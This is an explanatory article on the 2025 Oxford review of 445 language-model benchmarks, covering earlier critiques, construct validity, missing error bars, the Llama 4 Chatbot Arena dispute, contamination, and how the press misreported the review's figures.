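# Press reception and debate over the 2025 Oxford review of AI benchmarks by Andrew Bean, Ryan Kearns and colleagues

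## Criticism of AI benchmarks before November 2025

In November 2025, Andrew Bean, Ryan Othniel Kearns and colleagues, a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute, published *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 tests of AI language models. The team found at least one weakness in almost every test. Newspapers and technology sites reported the finding, often as a sign that companies overstate what AI can do. Much of the criticism was already familiar to specialists, who had been making parts of it since at least 2021.

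A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The Oxford review covers benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from text to predict the next word, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. One of the best-known benchmarks, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), dates from 2020 and has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from conceptual physics to professional accounting. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

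In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues trace benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which one to purchase. In the 1980s, IBM and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought the idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Everyone trained on the same public data, and a referee scored the entries. The aim then was to make researchers demonstrate performance instead of offering attractive theory.

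Developers now use scores both to steer their work and to advertise it. Google's chief executive announced in December 2023 that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first to beat human experts there; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was soon quoting "around 82" for Llama. Customers and investors look at leaderboards, public rankings of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, reckoned that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by one such ranking. Regulators have joined them. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help to establish whether a high-risk system is accurate and robust, and which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*

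### Construct validity

The Oxford review's central term, construct validity, comes from psychology. It was the main new idea of an American Psychological Association committee that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. Two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute, such as cheerfulness or the ability to plan experiments, that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. The Oxford authors call this attribute the phenomenon. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct.

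An employer who finds that people with high scores on a block-handling test become good workers can use the test for hiring without knowing why it works. The trouble starts when someone names what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but calling it a test of proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because it might instead pick out academically ambitious students, who mind failing more. The two interpretations lead to different predictions, which can be checked. In the invented data, scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness" (0.45) and have almost no relation to vocational aims. These results support the anxiety interpretation, although no single result settles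 the matter.

Like the anxiety test, a benchmark for "reasoning" or "harmlessness" cannot be checked against an outside measure that everyone accepts as final. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach, Desai and colleagues add that social scientists explicitly define a broad idea before they try to measure it, while machine learning researchers appear to jump straight from the idea to the test.

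### "General" ability and missing error bars, 2021–2024

Raji and her colleagues criticized benchmarks described as "general". Their paper's title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum of "everything in the whole wide world", walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room", and opens a door marked "Everything Else" to find himself outdoors. They argue that any dataset is finite and that someone chose its contents, often from whatever was easy to get. In their view, success on a benchmark supports claims about the tasks it contains, but not about language understanding or vision in general, even if more tasks are added.

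Their chief language example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its makers asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received 30 suggestions, and chose among them largely on practical grounds such as licensing, ease of formatting and whether models still had room to improve. They kept eight or nine, all in English and all requiring models to classify single sentences or pairs of sentences. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

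This is a position paper, and its argument does not affect the example of the employer with the blocks. If scores on an arbitrary set of tasks predicted performance on many other tasks, a buyer could use the scores and ignore what the test is said to measure. Raji and colleagues did not test whether they do. Microsoft's announcement, however, named what the test measured rather than predicting performance on other tasks, and that claim needs evidence beyond the score.

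The same point reached general readers in July 2024, when the nonprofit newsroom The Markup published *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*. "I think the benchmarks lack construct validity," Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of the 2021 paper, told The Markup. Rowan Zellers, lead author of HellaSwag, a 2019 test of how everyday scenes continue, said "we kind of just made these benchmarks up". The reporters also looked at the test files, including a section of MMLU with 1,000 "moral scenarios", one of which asks in effect whether it is clearly wrong to cook a sleeping baby. Bender said that people take correct answers as a sign that a model has learned good values, but that such answers do not make the model safe to use for decisions.

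Bender went further and held that systems like Gemini and Llama do not know how to reason. That is a separate claim, and critics cannot support it with a test that is too poor to show that a model can reason.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, published in November 2024, Miller (2024) criticized AI companies for printing the highest score in bold without asking whether the lead could be luck. Miller, who works at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a different draw would have produced a different score. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. HumanEval, a widely used coding test, has only 164 problems. A model that solves 84% of them has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the usual 95% confidence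 interval extends more than 5 points either way.

To show what this does to a comparison, Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. It trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, which poses school mathematics in many languages. Two wins to one for Dreadnought, it seems. But both models sat the same questions, and an analyst can compare them question by question, which removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. The intervals for Galleon's lead are then:

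| Benchmark | Galleon minus Dreadnought | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only the MATH interval excludes zero, so the only statistically significant difference favours Galleon. The simple formula can understate the error in real data. In DROP, a reading test, many questions are about the same passage, so they are not independent. When Miller accounted for this using scores from Anthropic's own models, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. This analysis does not address construct validity, since a score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing, and Miller takes no side on the merits of particular tests.

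### The European review and Chatbot Arena, 2025

In February 2025, Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in their own name, reviewed about 100 publications criticising AI benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. More than half dated from 2023 or later. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and the gaming of results.

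Their clearest case of a test that measured the wrong thing comes from medicine. An image model appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it was really detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, because most of the positive training images contained one. When the researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

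The European team started from well-cited critiques, followed citations, and kept only works mainly about the faults of benchmarks. This is a sensible way to survey the criticisms, but it cannot show how common the faults are, because researchers rarely write papers about a benchmark being sound. Estimating how common they are requires sampling the benchmarks themselves, as the Oxford team did.

Two months later attention moved to Chatbot Arena, a site that The Markup had described as a promising way to improve on fixed question sets. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method then turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. New prompts arrive every day, so there is no fixed set of questions to memorise.

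On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a score of 1417 on the site for "an experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. Meta offered a different version for download, which came 32nd when the site's operators added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced changes to their rules. In the votes they published, the experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with plenty of emoticons. It dropped from second place to fifth under a setting that discounts length and formatting.

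How serious this was is debatable. Even heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Maverick was not necessarily weak despite placing 32nd. Score differences on the site were often marginal, and by the figures in the research group Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it ranked 15th of 101 models at release on the group's combined index. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had had almost nothing to do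 with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may not be first-hand.

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one entry. Chatbot Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Each score reflects a model's strength plus some luck in who voted on what, so the highest of several scores is, on average, higher than a single version's score, even if all the versions are equally good. To test this, the team entered two identical copies of one of its own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

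Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits such noise by picking the best of many scores. Arena's better answer was that votes keep arriving after release and reduce the advantage of a lucky start. By its own analysis, 50 private tests would still add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less from then on. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and it promised to mark some scores as provisional until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

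Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Singh and colleagues disclose that several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The direction of the leaderboard's bias seems beyond dispute. It is probably modest for models listed for months and larger in the first days after a launch, when most headlines appear.

### Saturation, contamination and gaming

The Chatbot Arena case was an example of gaming, which means raising a model's leaderboard rank by choosing or tuning what is submitted, without a matching gain in the ability being tested. Leaderboard operators can counter this with rules, such as publishing every score or requiring developers to submit the same model they sell. Gaming is easier when a test's validity is already weak. If voters reward emoticons and tidy formatting, and readers treat the ranking as a measure of competence, a developer can raise its rank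 by tuning its model's style. But a company can also game a valid test by running it twenty times and reporting only the best run.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues recount a well-known case from 2023, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined how GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, performed on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved problems in the easy category that were published before 5 September 2021, but none published after that date. It had most likely memorised the older answers. The same questions could be excellent tests of programming for a model that had never seen them, and contamination can be addressed by writing new questions or keeping them secret.

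Another problem is saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a benchmark to tell them apart. Llama 4 Maverick scored 4% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The best score that Epoch AI lists for the benchmark in 2026 is 99%. The puzzles may still measure what they always did, but comparing the best models now requires a harder test.

None of these repairs fixes poor construct validity. Even if examiners wrote a new bar exam, kept it off the internet, made it so hard that the best model failed half of it, and allowed each company one attempt with the model it sells, the scores would still only show how well the models answer exam questions. As Narayanan told The Markup, it is not a lawyer's job to answer those all day.

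## What the Oxford review examined and found

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues estimated how common such faults are by reading papers that introduce new benchmarks. The review has 42 authors. Lead author Andrew Bean and second author Ryan Othniel Kearns are doctoral students at the Oxford Internet Institute, where the senior authors, Adam Mahdi and Luc Rocher, are associate professors. Their co-authors include Deborah Raji, who led the 2021 critique of "general" benchmarks, and researchers from Stanford, Yale, EPFL in Lausanne and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

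### From 46,114 papers to 445

The team began with 46,114 papers from six conferences. Those from three general machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) dated from 2018 to 2024, and those from three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) dated from 2020 onward. The team kept the 2,189 papers that had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. Only 14 of these dated from 2018 or 2019.

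Many of the 2,189 papers presented a new technique and reported its scores on existing benchmarks. To remove them, the team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to read each title and abstract and answer three questions in turn. This screening removed 1,251 papers for not introducing a benchmark, 92 for dealing with material other than text and images, and 324 because the benchmark was not their main contribution, leaving 522.

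As a check, the researchers sorted 50 randomly chosen papers by hand and found nine that belonged in the review. The model had kept eight of them. If it rejected suitable papers at the same rate throughout, the review is missing about 55, though nine papers are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

The team then divided the 522 papers among 29 reviewers by expertise. The reviewers rejected 77 and kept 445. For each paper they kept, they filled in a codebook, a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure, the task used to measure it, the metric that scores the answers, and the claims the benchmark's makers draw from the scores.

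Bean, Kearns and colleagues released the completed codebook on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. One entry covers C-Eval, a benchmark of 12,342 multiple-choice questions from Chinese school, university and other exams. Its reviewer recorded that the benchmark was meant to measure knowledge and reasoning in Mandarin and in a Chinese context, but that its makers had not defined this phenomenon. The reviewer also recorded that they had used readily available questions, reported a simple average, and offered no argument that the test was valid. The sample also includes Bean's earlier benchmark, LINGOLY, which consists of puzzles from linguistics olympiads. Its reviewer likewise recorded readily available questions and simple averages.

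### How often two reviewers agreed

Some of these questions call for judgement, so the team had two people review the same 46 papers independently. On average they gave matching answers 68.1% of the time. Some of those matches would occur even if both reviewers were guessing, and the team corrected for this with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. Random guessing gives a kappa of about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, which for a yes-or-no question corresponds to agreeing on about 76% of papers. Bean and colleagues call this moderate consistency, which is fair for the average, but reviewers agreed much less on the questions behind several of the best-known findings.

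| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Kappa for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Makers define the phenomenon | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Makers give evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Test uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.146 |
| Makers chose tasks only because they were readily available | 12.3% | 0.122 |
| Makers chose tasks partly for that reason | another 27.0% | 0.122 |
| Makers compare models with people | 32.4% | 0.610 |
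| Makers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |

The first row is the least reliable. Two reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon. If each had answered "yes" for a random 78% of papers, they would have agreed about 66% of the time. The double-reviewed sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could be somewhat higher, but 78.2% is at best a rough figure. The entry for WebShop, a test in which models shop on a mock website, suggests why. The reviewer answered "no" when asked whether the paper gave a definition, then in the next box described the ability WebShop is meant to test.

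### Definitions, tasks and claims

The three most common phenomena the team reported were reasoning (18.5% of benchmarks), alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values (8.1%), and code generation (5.7%). Of the papers that defined their phenomenon, 47.8% used a definition contested by specialists. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Of all 445 benchmarks, about 22% had no definition, 37% had a contested one and 41% had a widely agreed one.

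However, the authors later apply the 47.8% to all benchmarks, and it is unclear which reading is right. Reviewers answered the two questions separately, and they sometimes marked a phenomenon as contested when the paper had not defined it, as with C-Eval. The appendix lists 225 contested phenomena, 203 widely agreed and 27 not defined, which adds up to 455 benchmarks rather than 445.

The research team's own summaries are even less precise. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for the news site Transformer, Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. That is true only if contested definitions count as unclear. But a benchmark's makers can define a contested term such as harmlessness precisely, as the review recommends, and readers who prefer another definition will still know what the score refers to.

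Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a correct database query. About a third (32.3%) used partly real tasks, such as WebShop's, in which real people wrote the shopping requests but the shop was simulated. Tasks that resemble real ones, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%, and 40.7% used invented tasks, such as reading conversations between fictional characters and working out what each believes. A benchmark could fall into more than one group.

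A researcher who wants to isolate one skill may need an invented task, as psychologists often do. The researcher must then show that success on that task correlates with success elsewhere, and few benchmark makers tried. Bean, Kearns and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Based on the appendix counts, this figure seems to consist mostly of 119 benchmarks that reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting.

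About 39% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means choosing tasks because they are easy to get. Raji and colleagues had criticized the makers of GLUE for the same practice. Many benchmarks also reused older material, but the review gives conflicting figures. In the results, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. In the recommendations, 38.2% is the share that reused either benchmarks or exams, which is impossible if 42.6% reused earlier benchmarks.

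One result in the appendix is more favourable to benchmark makers, and the main text does not discuss it. Reviewers judged whether each paper's claims were consistent with the scope of its definition. They answered "yes" 435 times and "no" 18 times, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.854), so they rarely found makers claiming more than their own definitions allowed. A benchmark could still be a poor test or use a poor definition, and the question did not cover what companies later say about scores in their advertising.

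### Why missing statistics matter

Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Miller and others had already called for such methods.

Suppose that one model scores 85% on a benchmark and another scores 83%. If the test has 500 independent questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15/500 + 0.83 × 0.17/500) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

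Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 4.5 points. The first model leads by only 2 points, so the second could easily be the better one. With 5,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points, and the same lead is unlikely to be luck. The margin equals the lead at about 2,600 questions. Comparing the two models question by question, as Miller recommends, would usually narrow these margins.

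Some tests in the review are about as small as the first one. WebShop has 500 test instructions, and FOFO, which tests whether models can follow formatting instructions, has 494. But a result reported without statistics can still be right. For example, a 20-point lead on 500 questions is not a fluke. Bean and colleagues did not work out how many of the published comparisons would pass a proper statistical test, so the 16.0% measures how researchers report their results, not how often they name the wrong model as better.

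The missing statistics also explain much of the finding that almost every benchmark has a weakness. In the Transformer article, Bean and colleagues say that almost every benchmark fails to follow best practice in at least one of five key areas. Missing statistics alone would put 84% of benchmarks in that group, however good their questions are. A benchmark counts as having a weakness whether it leaves out a standard error or tests the wrong ability.

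### The eight recommendations and the GSM8K example

The team turned its findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. The first is to define the phenomenon being measured, including any parts of it that the test leaves out.

The second recommendation is to measure only the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to test. The review found that 21.1% of the benchmarks it examined require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation that programs can read. A model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong may score as if it could not solve it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues suggest testing formatting skill separately or allowing retries.

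Third, the tasks should be representative. The authors give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Makers should also include variations that trip up language models but not people, such as rewordings of the same question.

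The other recommendations are to acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse models' errors, and justify the test's validity. The authors do not expect every benchmark to meet every point. Confidence intervals, for instance, can take too much computation, so they ask benchmark makers to explain what they skipped and why. The authors say that a peer reviewer described the recommendations as, in a sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

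Bean and colleagues demonstrate the checklist on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems from 2021. GSM8K does well on several points. Its makers described both the ability they wanted to measure, informal reasoning, and the kind of problem they used to test it. They wrote original problems from a varied set of prompts and had people check them. They also reported results over several runs, with standard deviations.

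Bean, Kearns and colleagues also find gaps in GSM8K. Its makers said that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single score does not show which a model lacks. The problems also require arithmetic. The makers gave their own model a calculator, but Bean and colleagues would rather have built this into the benchmark, for example by letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program works out. Otherwise, two research teams may get different scores because only one gave its model a calculator. GSM8K's makers also did not analyse the models' errors, although later researchers sorted such errors into types and used them to improve models.

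The most serious gap concerns contamination. Bean and colleagues would have added secret questions and a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the test from their training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues gave models a new set of similar problems. Bean and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly, and infer that contamination was the likely cause, as with GPT-4 and the older Codeforces problems.

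Despite GSM8K's weaknesses in several areas of the checklist, they conclude that it is a "generally valid benchmark" for grade-school maths questions. Their reservation is about treating its score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Many of the 445 benchmarks may also be reasonable tests of what they most directly cover despite similar weaknesses, but the researchers did not publish such a verdict on each one.

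### Limits of the review

The team read papers and did not run any models, so they cannot say whether following the checklist would raise or lower a benchmark's scores, or by how much. The change could go either way because contamination makes models look better than they are, while awkward formatting rules make them look worse. For example, the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), describes a model that solves a logic puzzle but loses the credit because of a complicated answer format.

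The reviewers also judged each benchmark by the paper that introduced it. Some faults are permanent, such as a set of questions that covers only half of what the benchmark is meant to measure, but others are easy to repair later. For example, anyone with a model's answers can compute a standard error, even if the benchmark's makers never did.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that most papers had only one main reviewer and that GPT-4o mini may have screened out suitable papers. They also note that limiting the review to six conferences excluded benchmarks from specialised fields and those that companies release without formal peer review. The search ended with 2024, so it missed newer benchmarks. Because it relied on keywords, it could also have missed papers whose titles and abstracts refer to a "test" or "dataset" but never to a "benchmark".

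The review's percentages may not hold for the benchmarks that companies quote when they launch a model. They give every benchmark equal weight, so a test of Ancient Greek language models counts as much as one that every developer uses. The paper's appendix does not list the 445 benchmarks, and the paper gives no separate results for the most widely quoted ones. Those could be better than average, because many researchers have examined them, or worse, because their questions have had more time to leak into training data.

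## How the press reported the review in November 2025

Oxford announced the review on 4 November 2025, about four weeks before the NeurIPS conference. The Oxford Internet Institute opened its press release by saying that many tests of the "capabilities and safety" of language models "lack scientific rigour". The first key finding it listed was that only 16% of the studies had used statistical methods when comparing models, so a reported lead could be due to chance. The second concerned unclear definitions.

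Journalists drew two different stories from the opening. Robert Booth of the Guardian, writing the same day, presented the review as bad news about safety tests, while Jared Perlo of NBC News presented it as a sign that tests exaggerate what AI can do. Other outlets, from British trade sites to Breitbart in the United States, repeated one of these accounts. The Decoder stayed closest to the review's own figures.

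The institute offered journalists interviews with Bean, Mahdi and Rocher, which probably explains why the Guardian and NBC quoted Bean or Mahdi but not Kearns, the second author. In the release, Mahdi praised the project for "bringing together leading AI labs", which many readers would take to mean companies such as OpenAI or Google. Neither company is among the 14 institutions listed on the paper, most of which are universities. The rest include the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

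### Definitions and the 16% figure

One of the most widely repeated errors came from Oxford's press office, which wrote that around half of the benchmarks did not clearly define their terms. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had actually counted definitions that specialists dispute. The claim soon appeared in Gülen's *Oxford study finds AI benchmarks often exaggerate model performance* (2025), an article for the technology site Dataconomy. It also appeared in a report by The Register, another technology site, as quoted in Briefly's *AI benchmarks hampered by bad science*.

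| Who | What they wrote about definitions |
|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, in the paper | 78.2% of benchmarks define the phenomenon; 47.8% of those definitions are contested |
| Bean and colleagues, on their lab's website | Roughly half lack "clear, uncontested definitions" |
| Oxford Internet Institute, in the press release | Around half test abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean" |
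| Gülen | Nearly half "fail to clearly define their testing goals" |
| The Register, quoted by Briefly | About half lack a clear definition "of those terms or how to measure them" |

The Register's version differs most from the review. The review included only papers that presented a working test and reported how language models scored on it, so every benchmark in the sample had some method of measurement. The reviewers asked whether that method was a good one.

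The press reported the 16% figure more accurately. In *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*, on the Scottish site Digit, Quinn correctly described it as the share of benchmarks that used statistical methods when comparing models. The Register described it as the share that use "rigorous scientific methods" to do so, which wrongly implied that a missing significance test made the rest of the work unscientific. According to Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*, the lack of statistics left most results without "any quantifiable indication of reliability".

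The 16% figure concerns only comparisons between models, not the probability that a benchmark is accurate. That wording makes it easy for readers to mistake the figure for the share of benchmarks they can trust.

### The safety story

The Guardian and Computing both reported the review alongside two recent events, Google's withdrawal of its Gemma model and new restrictions at the chatbot company Character.ai. Computing also listed the UK AI Security Institute first among the researchers' employers and Oxford last, although Oxford had led the work and its press office had listed the institute fifth among seven partners. Quinn's headline called the researchers "security experts".

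Quinn went on to describe the whole sample as "AI safety benchmarks", and Tom's Guide made the same claim in its headline, *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds*. Only about 36 of the 445 benchmarks (8.1%) were mainly about alignment, and more than twice as many were about reasoning. Some tests of bias or factual accuracy may be listed under other headings, so 8.1% is not an exact figure for safety tests. But the sample also includes tests of school mathematics, database queries and online shopping, and flaws in those are no reason to worry about safety testing.

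The press's emphasis on safety has some basis in the paper. Bean and colleagues singled out alignment as an area where benchmark makers often rely on contested terms such as "harmlessness". However, they gave no separate figures for the other weaknesses of alignment benchmarks, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether alignment benchmarks are worse than others in those respects. As an example of a clear definition guiding a test's design, they cited a safety evaluation, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues. None of the safety-themed reports in Computing, Tom's Guide and Digit mentioned this example.

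The link to Gemma is weaker still. Google removed the model from AI Studio, its site for developers, after Gemma invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against US senator Marsha Blackburn and gave links to news articles that did not exist. Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not as a source of facts. The episode would count against benchmarks if Gemma had first scored well on a test of factual accuracy, but none of the three sites reported such a score. Tom's Guide, which called the model "Gamma", wrote more generally that companies had launched models with high benchmark scores "only to fail when released to the public", but gave no example of a score that had misled anyone.

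Character.ai had just barred teenagers from open-ended conversations with its chatbots after what Computing called "several disturbing incidents". The ban concerned who should be allowed to use a product and how. Better benchmarks might have given some warning of the incidents, but the Oxford team did not study the company or its tests.

Computing also told its readers that the flaws in the benchmarks meant that scores "may be irrelevant or even misleading". The words come from the paper's introduction, which explains why construct validity matters before presenting any results. There, the team writes that if a test of "intelligence" has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent. They apply the words Computing quoted only to high scores on tests with low validity, and they never worked out how many of the 445 benchmarks fall into that group. Some surely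 do, but GSM8K, a school mathematics test that the team examined in detail, does not. They judged it "generally valid" for its own subject despite several weaknesses.

In another sentence, Computing merged two separate statements from the review. Bean and colleagues wrote in the abstract of patterns that "undermine the validity of the resulting claims", and in the introduction that almost all the papers had a weakness in at least one area. Computing reported that almost all the tests had weaknesses that undermine validity. This is much harsher than either original statement, because a paper could be counted among "almost all" for leaving out a standard error. The site also presented the review's phrase about a "pressing need for shared standards and best practices" as something Bean had said.

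Unlike most other outlets, Computing reported that AI companies also run private tests, which the researchers had not examined. This matters for a story about safety because a company may rely on its own tests as well as published ones when deciding whether to release a model. But Computing also wrongly called the 445 benchmarks "the most widely used tests". The team had collected them from conference papers, whether or not anyone used them afterwards.

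### The exaggeration story

NBC based its report on interviews with Bean and Mahdi, which Gülen retold at length on 12 November. Gülen's article still gives the publication day as "Tuesday", although the paper came out on Tuesday of the previous week, 4 November, and it wrongly describes a team of 42 researchers as "over three dozen institutions". It is otherwise one of the more informative reports. It explains construct validity, using the example of a benchmark meant to measure proficiency in Russian through nine tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions from Russian-language Wikipedia. It also includes Bean's remark that the many demands on an evaluation have to be balanced against one another.

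Gülen began by writing that methods of evaluating AI "often overstate performance", but the review did not measure this. Measuring it would have required comparing benchmark scores with a better measure of the same abilities, and the researchers did not test any models.

The Oxford Internet Institute's press office had given three examples, one of which showed how a test can understate a model's ability. In that example, a model solves a logic puzzle but "looks worse than it really is" because of the answer format. The other two examples fit NBC's story because they show ability being overstated. A model may do well on short maths questions and then fail when someone changes the numbers or the wording. People may also credit a model with "doctor-level expertise" because it scored well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, although exams are only a small part of a doctor's work.

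In the medical example, the score could be accurate even though people draw exaggerated conclusions from it. Bean and colleagues seldom found benchmark makers drawing such conclusions in their own papers. If overselling is common, much of it probably happens later, in advertising and the news, which the review did not cover.

The researchers encouraged the stronger reading in what they said outside the paper. Mahdi told NBC that benchmarks can be "alarmingly misleading", and that researchers often measure "completely different concepts" from the ones they intend. On their lab's website, Bean and colleagues asked whether there was "a scientific crisis in AI evaluations" and wrote that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The paper contains no count of benchmarks that fail to measure what they should, so it does not support the word "most". A reporter who had read only the website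 could reasonably have written a harsher article than the evidence supported.

Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds* took this furthest. Its subheading about AI models was "They're dumber than you think and they might be cheating." The first half does not follow from the review, because evidence that a test is unreliable does not show that the models are less capable than people think. The second half refers to contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. The Oxford authors considered this likely even when developers act in good faith. Gizmodo's explanation further down was fairer, and described contamination without accusing anyone.

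Gizmodo also attributed to the researchers the sentence "Many benchmarks are not valid measurements of their intended targets." That sentence does not appear in the paper's main text, where the researchers describe practices that weaken validity but do not declare many benchmarks invalid.

Both Gizmodo and Gülen used GSM8K as their main example, with a comparison that Mahdi had offered NBC. Mahdi said that a first grader who answers "seven" to two plus five is right, but that this does not show that a fifth grader has mastered mathematical reasoning. The comparison understates the difficulty of GSM8K, whose questions are word problems that take several steps to solve. Bean, Kearns and colleagues made a milder criticism, that the benchmark's makers should have explained how solving such problems relates to logical reasoning more broadly. Neither Gizmodo nor Gülen mentioned that the review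 found GSM8K generally valid. Gizmodo reported the "significant performance drops" when researchers gave models new questions of the same kind, but its wording suggests that the Oxford team ran the experiment. Zhang and colleagues had run it a year earlier.

### "Ph.D. level intelligence" and the launch of GPT-5

Bean's best-known remark from the NBC interview was about companies' claims that a model "achieves Ph.D. level intelligence". "You need to really take it with a grain of salt," he said, explaining that the researchers were not sure anyone was measuring this especially well. Gizmodo opened its article with the same theme and proposed "taking those degrees back".

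Bean did not name a company in the remark, but OpenAI had made such a claim three months earlier. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* that chief executive Sam Altman told journalists before the launch that using GPT-5 felt like a conversation with a "PhD-level expert", whatever the subject. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that using the model should feel like chatting with a helpful friend with "PhD‑level intelligence".

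That line comes from a passage about tone, in which OpenAI also promises less flattery and fewer emojis. Like Altman's remark, it describes an impression, and OpenAI cited no test result for it. Criticism of how researchers measure PhD-level intelligence therefore only partly applies, since nobody had claimed to measure it.

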